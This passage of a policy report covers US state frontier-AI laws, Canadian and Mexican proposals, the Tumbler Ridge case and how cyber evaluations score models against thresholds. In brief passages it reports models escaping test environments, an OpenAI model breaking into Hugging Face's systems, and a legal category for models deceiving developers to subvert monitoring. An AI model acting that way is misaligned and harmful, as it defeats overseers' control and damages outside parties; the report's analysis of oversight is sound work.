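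This arrangement can be harder on companies that make precise promises than on those that make vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that completes more than half of a named set of hacking tasks, unless outside testers have failed to break its safeguards in 200 hours of trying. Another promises to release a model only when its leadership considers the remaining risk acceptable. Both frameworks cover the second and third topics. An investigator could show that the first company broke its promise by checking two numbers, but for the second would have to prove that its leaders did not consider the risk acceptable. A company's lawyers might well prefer the second wording for this reason, although customers, insurers and staff may push for the first.

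A developer can also change its thresholds. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The laws don't specify what counts as an adequate justification, and no one has to approve the change. The 30 days seem to run from the date of the change, so a developer could raise a threshold, release a model under it and publish the revised framework a few weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, which makes the new threshold harder to hide.

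That summary goes into a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report contains seven basic items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers may publish all of this in a system card, the document in which they usually report test results. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that others can verify claims more easily, although this does not make incompatible measurements comparable.

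Developers can redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because a precise account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But the public may therefore know least about the seventh topic, weight security.

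The first topic on the list leaves room for a real standard. If NIST or an international body published a test with a pass mark, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it approached incorporating that standard, though it could probably say that it preferred its own test.

### Reporting a critical safety incident

The second half of each law concerns events. A frontier developer of any size has to report a "critical safety incident", and the three laws define this in essentially the same words. There are four categories:

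- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

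If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the first category until somebody got hurt, which might be months later. Earlier versions of SB 53 were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the restriction to events that "actually result in harm" among the changes sponsors made to address opposition.

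Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that this gets the purpose of reporting backwards. An event with mass casualties will be in the news anyway, so a report adds little, while a near miss could teach regulators something new. Only the fourth category doesn't require actual harm, but the developer has to decide whether the model was being deceptive and whether the episode shows that catastrophic risk has increased. Both are hard to establish before an investigation, which the report is supposed to help start. They wrote the article after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and concluded that even that event arguably didn't have to be reported.

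There is something to say for a narrow definition. A state office with few AI specialists could drown in reports of models that behaved oddly in a test, and developers might stop looking for odd behaviour if each discovery created paperwork. But the paperwork is so light that this is a weak defence of the present definition. A California report must contain only:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
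- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

That list does not require the developer to explain which safeguard failed, how it detected the problem, how long the incident lasted or whether it had seen warning signs. New York uses the same four items. Illinois also includes all four in its reporting system, but its clause on the developer's own disclosure lists only the first three.

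The three states start their reporting deadlines at slightly different moments. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can therefore start before a developer finishes its internal investigation. Companies that operate in all three states will probably work to the 72-hour limit everywhere once it takes effect.

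If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This disclosure need not go to the office that handles ordinary reports. All three laws allow the developer to file an amended report when it learns more, but none requires it, so a first report with few details may remain the only one.

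In California, ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page on the Cal OES website, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries about internal use. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to review. The page gives no count of the reports received, and no other official count appears to be public as of early December 2026. It is quite possible that no incidents have been reported, given how much has to happen before an event qualifies.

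New York will give the job to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Illinois chose its emergency management agency, and developers there must also send the report to the Attorney General.

All three laws also allow federal incident reporting to substitute for the state's own system. According to the text reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, California's Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated federal standards satisfies the state's reporting rules by doing so, and violates state law if it doesn't. Federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could therefore become compulsory in California for any company that chose this route. New York has a similar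 provision but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

### Internal use and who sees the reports

Developers usually have more capable models inside the company than they sell, so the laws require separate, confidential reports on internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to the change. Illinois has a similar requirement.

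The phrase "any assessment" matters because the laws set no minimum requirements for how thorough an assessment must be or which tests it should include. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting duties triggered by a risk assessment can give companies a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. The tenth topic in the framework limits this somewhat, because a developer that promises regular internal assessments must carry them out. But the developer also chooses how often and how rigorously it promises to assess.

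An earlier version of SB 53 would have made information about these internal assessments public. The final law exempts them from California's public records act, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports. Cal OES must restrict access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. New York and Illinois have comparable exemptions.

Officials can share incident reports with other parts of government. In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois leave out the internal-use summaries, but New York's explicitly includes them. The difference matters because a summary of what an unreleased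 model can do may be more useful to the NSA or CAISI than to a state disaster agency, as Arnold and Llerena argue in more general terms.

In California and Illinois, employees can also inform the state. Both states protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal process for such concerns. Sponsors removed contractors from California's version during negotiations. New York's amended act has no equivalent section. Employee reports are an important form of verification because a safety engineer may be the only person able to tell the state that a company's practice no longer matches its published framework.

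The public eventually gets a yearly summary of incidents. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029, and both will include recommended changes to the law.

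These reports may contain little, because only a few companies train models above the computing threshold and the definition of an incident is narrow. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, describing them in any detail risks identifying the companies, while aggregating them may leave little more than the number of incidents. California's Attorney General will face the same difficulty when publishing anonymized information about whistleblower reports each year.

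### Outside audits and changes since the summer

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this a first for any US state AI law, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond California and New York. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement.

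From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises or restrict copying and note-taking.

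The auditor's report has to state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It also covers the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can request access, but the developer can generally keep its redactions.

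This improves verification because the auditor can compare what a developer promised with what it did, using internal records that journalists and customers won't see. But the audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits, and that section sets no pass mark. If a company's framework allows it to release a model that fails half its safety tests, the auditor can truthfully certify that the release complies. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but these are of limited help because financial auditors check accounts against rules the company didn't write, while the AI auditor in Illinois will mostly check a company against its own commitments.

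No state appears to have amended its frontier law between the summer and early December 2026, but California has passed related legislation. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state will certify verification organizations with enough technical expertise to review models objectively and recommend ways to address the risks they find. These laws should increase the supply of qualified outside assessors, but they don't seem to require a frontier developer to hire one.

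*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the same 18 September order told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. More bills followed on 30 September. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as part of the state's AI safety framework, but they mainly concern workplaces, health care, deepfakes and gene synthesis. The changes it describes do not alter the duties in SB 53.

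The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations also call for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for companies to report more kinds of incident. These proposals would need further action to become binding, but they are a fairly clear admission that existing law leaves the standards to companies and doesn't require outside testing.

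### Trust but verify

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a working group of AI experts convened by Newsom, makes the case for laws of this kind under the name "trust but verify". In a press release the following month, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as building on that approach.

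The approach is meant to resolve the evidence dilemma, the choice between regulating too early and too late. Companies follow their own published methods, while the state bans lying and collects information about what goes wrong. After a few years, legislators should be able to see which promises companies kept, which tests gave useful warnings and which kinds of incident nobody expected. They can then use that evidence to write stricter rules.

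Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on roughly these grounds but insist that it shouldn't be "the final chapter". They think California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also think much depends on early administrative choices, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort the reports they receive. Some of the people behind the report have since moved to organisations where they can test these views: one writer to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

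Some signs suggest the approach is working. Before SB 53, publishing a safety framework was voluntary, and the Legislature found that some developers were not reporting consistently or sufficiently. Now every large developer must publish one. Two more states have adopted stricter versions of the model that require faster reporting, and Illinois also requires audits. Within the law's first year, California's experts recommended much stricter rules, which is the kind of progression supporters promised.

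But it isn't clear that the reporting channels produced the evidence that led to proposals for stronger rules. The announcement of the November recommendations refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but it doesn't mention any report to Cal OES. In the best-known case, the public learned what had happened because Hugging Face disclosed a breach and OpenAI then chose to explain its part in it. Much of the evidence seems to have come through routes that would have existed without SB 53.

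A deeper objection concerns the quality of the evidence. If every company uses its own measure, a regulator who reads all the reports still can't tell which model is more dangerous or which company is more careful. Suppose that Developer A reports that its model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and Developer B reports 60%. B's model looks twice as capable. But A gave its model one attempt at each task, while B allowed ten and counted a task as complete if any attempt succeeded. If the tasks are equally hard and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

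1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

B's model reaches 60% with a *p* of only about 9%. A's model, with a *p* of 30%, would complete about 97% of the tasks if it also had ten attempts. A's model is therefore much more capable, and a regulator who compared the headline figures would rank the two models in the wrong order. Real tasks differ in difficulty and attempts aren't fully independent, so the actual gap wouldn't match these figures exactly. The regulator would also have to allow for differences in each model's tasks, time limits and tools.

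Different thresholds make this worse. If A's framework requires extra safeguards at 25% and B's at 70%, A's model triggers them while B's doesn't. Both companies have followed their own frameworks and can pass an Illinois audit. The regulator can't tell from this whether B was careless or built a weaker model and tested it more generously.

The legislatures seem to have recognised the problem. The findings at the start of SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's findings use nearly the same words about disclosures. But the laws standardise only the list of topics, so two companies must write under the same ten headings but can report different measurements under each one.

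California's agencies have limited power to fix this under SB 53. The sponsors removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. Instead, from 2027 the Department of Technology will send the Legislature annual recommendations on the definitions that determine who is covered. New York went further by letting its new office make rules to implement its act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. That power is mostly about information, so it could probably support a common reporting format, but using it to set a pass mark would be hard to justify.

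The risk of locking in a bad method is a good reason not to impose a single test, but a weaker reason not to make companies disclose how they ran their own tests. A rule could require them to report the number of tasks, the attempts allowed per task, the time and computing power for each attempt, the state of the model's safeguards, and the raw results, without prescribing the tasks or a minimum score. In the example above, knowing the number of attempts would have been enough to correct the ranking.

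## What applies in Canada and Mexico?

Neither Canada nor Mexico has a law in force on the security of frontier models. A Canadian bill to regulate powerful AI systems lapsed in a House of Commons committee. Since then, Canada has relied on a voluntary code, a small research institute and general guidance. Its Parliament is now considering an online safety bill that covers chatbots. Mexico has several proposals but no statute.

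### The Canadian act that lapsed

The Canadian government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed privacy reforms. The law firm Gowling WLG describes AIDA as Canada's first attempt to legislate for both high-impact and general-purpose AI systems. The original text covered only "high-impact" systems and left their definition to regulations. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was tabled, and in late 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems.

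Under those amendments, a company that wanted to offer a general-purpose system in Canada would first have had to:

- assess the harm that could foreseeably result from its use;
- take measures to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether they worked;
- make human oversight of the system possible;
- write a plain-language description of what the system could do and where it fell short.

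It would also have had to report serious harm to a new AI and Data Commissioner, who could have demanded records and ordered an audit. Breaking these rules could have cost up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. But AIDA left any measure, test procedure or pass mark to later regulations.

Champagne warned in his covering letter that delay could leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years", according to a bulletin from the law firm Fasken (2023). The committee began its detailed review only in April 2024. Gowling WLG thinks that combining AI with privacy reform made agreement harder. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the Governor General prorogued Parliament, ending the session. Prorogation "entirely terminated" every bill that had not received royal assent, according to Fasken (2025). Bill C-26, on the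 security of telecommunications and critical computer systems, lapsed the same day.

### The voluntary code of 2023

The Canadian government published the Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems in September 2023 as a stopgap. A few dozen organisations signed it over the next 18 months. BlackBerry, OpenText, TELUS and the Toronto developer Cohere were among the first, and IBM joined later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed by early 2025, so the code did not cover most of the companies that train frontier models.

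Its measures on testing and security are sensible but general. Developers promise to test a system with a wide variety of methods before deployment, attack it themselves to find vulnerabilities, assess cybersecurity risks such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data), and benchmark the model against recognised standards. If the system will be open to the public, they also promise an outside audit before release. After release, they promise to keep a database of reported incidents.

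The code has no numerical criteria. It doesn't name the recognised standards, set a minimum amount of adversarial testing or describe a result that should stop a release. A company could comply by attacking its model for an afternoon, even if another spent six months doing so. Signatories don't have to publish their results, so a customer couldn't tell which company had tested more.

### The safety institute and the Cyber Centre

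Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. It is separate from the American centre with the same initials, CAISI, and has no statutory power to make a developer hand over a model. Much of its work is funding research and testing methods with other governments. In July 2025 an international network of such institutes, including Canada's, published an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run comparable tests and did not set a score that a model should reach.

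The national strategy of June 2026 commits C$50 million to expand the institute, partly so that it can carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models", according to the legal directory Legal 500. The strategy also proposes a Canadian certification for trusted AI. This could eventually produce a pass mark, since a certificate needs some criterion for refusing an applicant, but applying would presumably be voluntary.

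The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's electronic intelligence agency, publishes advice and has co-signed international guides. One of these, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which came from British and American agencies in November 2023, advises developers to release a model only after a security evaluation such as benchmarking or red-teaming. Another, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA led in 2024, advises organisations to isolate the storage of model weights and restrict access to them. Neither guide specifies a benchmark or a score.

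### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and, according to The Standard, injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The case involved a person misusing a chatbot, not a model escaping a test or breaking into anything, so the dispute was about how a company monitors its users and when it should report one.

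O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter dated 26 February to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. They found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered contacting the police. About a dozen employees debated it, and some saw signs of a real danger, according to The Standard's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

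OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, and *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an officer confirming this. The British Columbia government says that OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention its concerns about the account. The company asked the province for a police contact the next day.

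No Canadian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the account in June 2025. Federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require it to. Only OpenAI's own threshold applied. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, sees this as a gap in the law as well as a mistake by one company.

Solomon summoned company officials to Ottawa and demanded new safety measures, as Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters. The letter that followed the meeting made four main promises. OpenAI would:

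- keep strengthening its criteria for referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and experts;
- set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to help in their own area;
- improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

OpenAI made the last promise after learning that the shooter had opened a second account, which it found only once the shooter's name became public. Some months before the letter, the company had loosened its referral criteria so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

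Outsiders can't easily check that statement, because OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds or how often its reviewers get such decisions wrong. The right threshold is also hard to choose. Suppose a service has 300 million users, 30 of whom are planning an attack, and its system catches 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users. If the company referred every flagged account, the police would receive 27 correct reports and about 3,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than 1% would be right. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but they can also dismiss a real warning, which is apparently what happened here.

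These are good reasons for caution about reporting, but they don't justify letting the company alone decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable. A government could limit both kinds, or at least require companies to publish how many flagged accounts they review and how many they refer.

### What Canada has proposed since AIDA

Solomon has argued that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation. The new government launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, after a consultation that the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says had over 11,000 participants. The Government of Canada says in *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that it makes security and safety "paramount". But Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) that the strategy includes no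 plan for AI-specific regulation and relies on new privacy and online safety laws.

The government introduced the online safety law, Bill C-34, six days later. In its explanation of the bill, the government concedes that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to audit companies, issue compliance orders and impose penalties.

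The main duties for chatbots are in sections 48 to 58 of the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). An operator must take "adequate" measures against the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves in certain harmful ways, such as posing as a doctor or encouraging suicide. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

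The bill doesn't quantify "adequate." For social media, it at least lists factors that the commission must consider, including how well the measures work and how large the service is, but the chatbot sections have no equivalent list. Each operator must publish a digital safety plan with its own assessment of the risks, its measures, and the indicators it uses to judge them. As with the frameworks that US state laws require, companies could choose indicators that nobody can compare.

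The bill would also do little for the security of frontier models. Its seven categories of harmful content include incitement to violence and terrorist material, but not working malware. A chatbot service counts under the bill only if it is available to the public in Canada, so a model that broke out of a developer's private test wouldn't normally qualify. Regulations could add other types of harmful behaviour, but it would be difficult to extend a law on user safety to the theft of model weights.

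Bill C-34 wouldn't fully cover even the Tumbler Ridge case. An operator would have to describe its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and report how many notifications it made. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that this is a duty to publish policies and statistics instead of a duty to report an incident. The bill doesn't expressly require a company to count the accounts it considered reporting but didn't, which would have been the most useful figure in this case. A regulation on users who express violent intentions could perhaps go further and require a call to the police.

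Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* warns that the act's precise scope won't be known until the government circulates draft regulations. During debate in October, one MP defended this approach by claiming that settling every issue in the bill would take 1,500 pages. Geist (2026) found that implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. The bill was still before the committee in early December, and amendments seemed likely, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

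Ministers have sounded tougher. In September, Solomon affirmed that Canada would have a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*), apparently meaning the Digital Safety Commission. The same month, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On 3 December, Solomon called for a global AI safety board "very quickly" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

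### The Paris declaration

Canada's most specific statement on testing frontier models is the declaration it signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of governments that signed, which also includes Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a later list that includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere signed, but neither list includes Google, Meta or xAI, or the governments of the United States and Mexico.

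The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards and test methods. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could make it much easier to compare companies that each test in their own way. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Under the text, governments and companies should also classify incidents the same way and share information about serious ones.

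The declaration has no figures, deadlines or penalties. Its strongest commitment is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Canada doesn't yet have a binding standard for frontier models, so developers there have little to comply with for now. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes the retort that anyone who wants to know how effective the industry's voluntary standards are should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge. That is a fair criticism of relying on promises, though the declaration is mostly about other risks. A common test format would also be useful groundwork for a binding rule.

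### Mexico

Mexico has no general AI law in force, and no Mexican rule appears to require a developer to evaluate a frontier model. Several bills are pending. A senator from the governing party, Morena, proposed a national AI law on 11 February (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*). According to the law firm Basham, the bill went to two Senate committees. Two deputies from the opposition PRI proposed another bill on the regulation and ethical use of AI, which the lower house's gazette published in June (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2026).

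In April, the AI commission of Mexico's Senate was also still drafting its own text, which could become the country's first comprehensive AI law, with possible prison terms, according to PYMNTS's *Mexico Moves Toward AI Rules That Could Put Violators Behind Bars* (2026). The commission's president, Rolando Zapata Bello, told Vocero that the aim was an essential and basic legal framework, with a separate national strategy.

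El Cronista reports that the Senate proposal sorts infractions into three levels and focuses on practices such as sexual deepfakes and election manipulation. It would also prohibit operating autonomous systems capable of seriously harming people. That ban could in principle cover a frontier model that can attack a hospital's network, but a court would need a test for deciding when a model is too capable, and the reported proposal doesn't seem to include one. Basham cautions that regulating before people understand AI's consequences can be counterproductive. Mexico could avoid some of that risk by adopting a test that another country had already tried, but no such test exists.

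### The three countries compared

| Part of a standard | United States | Canada | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cyber capability in the federal process; developers choose their own under state laws | Developers choose their own under the voluntary code | None |
| Test procedure | Classified or mostly unpublished federally; the developer's own under state laws | The developer's own | None |
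| Pass mark | None public | None | None |
| Verifier | The NSA and CAISI, with developers' cooperation; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No body with legal powers over frontier models; Bill C-34 would add a commission for chatbots | None |
| Consequence | State fines for breaking disclosure, framework and reporting duties | Bad publicity; Bill C-34 would add penalties for chatbot operators | None in force |

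Most frontier developers are American, so people in Canada and Mexico benefit indirectly from whatever American tests and state laws achieve. But the Canadian and Mexican governments have no automatic right to see the confidential reports that developers send to California or the results of the NSA's classified tests.

If Bill C-34 passes, Canada could set a numerical standard for chatbots by regulation, without another act of Parliament. The crisis rule would be the easiest to start with, because a tester could simulate 1,000 users who express an intention to kill someone and count how often the chatbot interrupts the conversation. A similar standard for containment or for protecting model weights would probably need a different law.

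## How do developers and testers measure security now?

There is no public pass mark, so developers and government testers have designed measurements for their own purposes. Developers use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether to release it. Many of the published numbers measure cyber capability, probably because it is easier to score than safeguards or protection.

### From tasks to a score

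A common cyber evaluation is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester builds a computer system with a weakness in it and hides a short string of text, the "flag", inside. A model that returns the right string must normally have found a way in, and a simple program can check the answer. Turning such exercises into a score takes five steps:

1. The tester chooses the tasks, which could be competition puzzles, known flaws in real software, or simulated networks with many machines.
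2. The tester sets up the model with tools, such as a command line, and a budget of time or computing power.
3. The model attempts each task, usually several times, because its approach varies from one run to the next.
4. A program, an expert or another model grades the attempts.
5. The tester compares the result with a threshold.

Testers' choices at every step affect the result. A tester who stops each attempt after two hours will record a failure for a model that needs three. A high score on competition puzzles can overstate what a model would do in an actual attack, because the puzzles have neat solutions and a real company's network may not. The score can also understate what the model would do, since real attackers don't have to stop when the test's budget runs out.

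A model that solves a task in 10% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The 65% figure better reflects the danger from an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but the 10% figure is closer if the first failure would alert the target's security staff.

A regulator can't reliably convert one figure into the other from a published average. Suppose that a model solves half the tasks in a test 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average over single attempts is also 10%, but its score with ten attempts per task is

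0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

or 45% instead of 65%. To make the conversion, the regulator would need the results for each task.

### When a score is close to the line

Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards for any model able to solve at least 40% of a certain kind of hacking task. A tester gives a model one attempt at each of 40 such tasks, chosen at random, and it solves 12. Its score of 30% looks well below the threshold.

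With so few tasks, the usual approximation for a confidence interval is a little crude, so a careful tester might use the Wilson interval instead. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, its two ends are

[*p* + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 40, this gives roughly 18% to 45%. The line is inside the interval, so the test can't settle which side of it the model is on.

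The rule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks a model could solve before the stronger safeguards applied.

| What the rule requires | Most tasks a model can solve without triggering safeguards |
|---|---|
| The developer shows that the true rate is below 40% (the whole interval is under the line) | 9 |
| The score itself is below 40% | 15 |
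| The regulator shows that the true rate is above 40% (the whole interval is over the line) | 22 |

A model that solves 12 tasks would need the safeguards under the first rule but not under the other two. All three rules use the same measure, test and threshold, yet the strictest allows fewer than half as many solved tasks as the most lenient.

More tasks would narrow the interval. A model that solved 30 out of 100 would have an interval of about 22% to 39.6%, which is just below the threshold.

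A rule would also have to limit retesting. Under the middle rule, a model with a true success rate of 45% on such tasks has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 40% on 40 fresh tasks. If its developer could run the test three times and submit only the lowest score, that score would be below 40% about half the time. Requiring developers to report every run would address this with fairly little effort.

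### What triggers stronger safeguards

The thresholds developers use are quite different from a 40% cutoff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

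OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. These descriptions don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

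OpenAI applied the definition to its Astra model on 6 August. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It then tightened security and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. This resembles the strictest rule in the table above, because OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to act. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Outsiders couldn't tell from the August announcement how close Astra was to the threshold, because it gives no scores.

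Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't have a separate cyber threshold at all. Its four thresholds concern:

- help with producing known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- help with developing new ones;
- AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings;
- automation of research in important fields, including AI itself.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did cover cyber operations, according to METR's comparison of company policies. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

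The policy's main numerical triggers are for AI research. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together give a ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). These triggers are unusually precise for a safety policy, but someone still has to judge how much of the speed-up came from automation.

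According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work, but qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. The company's main policy doesn't specify what level of model ability makes these safeguards necessary or would allow the company to relax them.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, as METR described it in December 2025, covers cyber risks and defines the levels as those at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the level is also defined without a number, as enough extra help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

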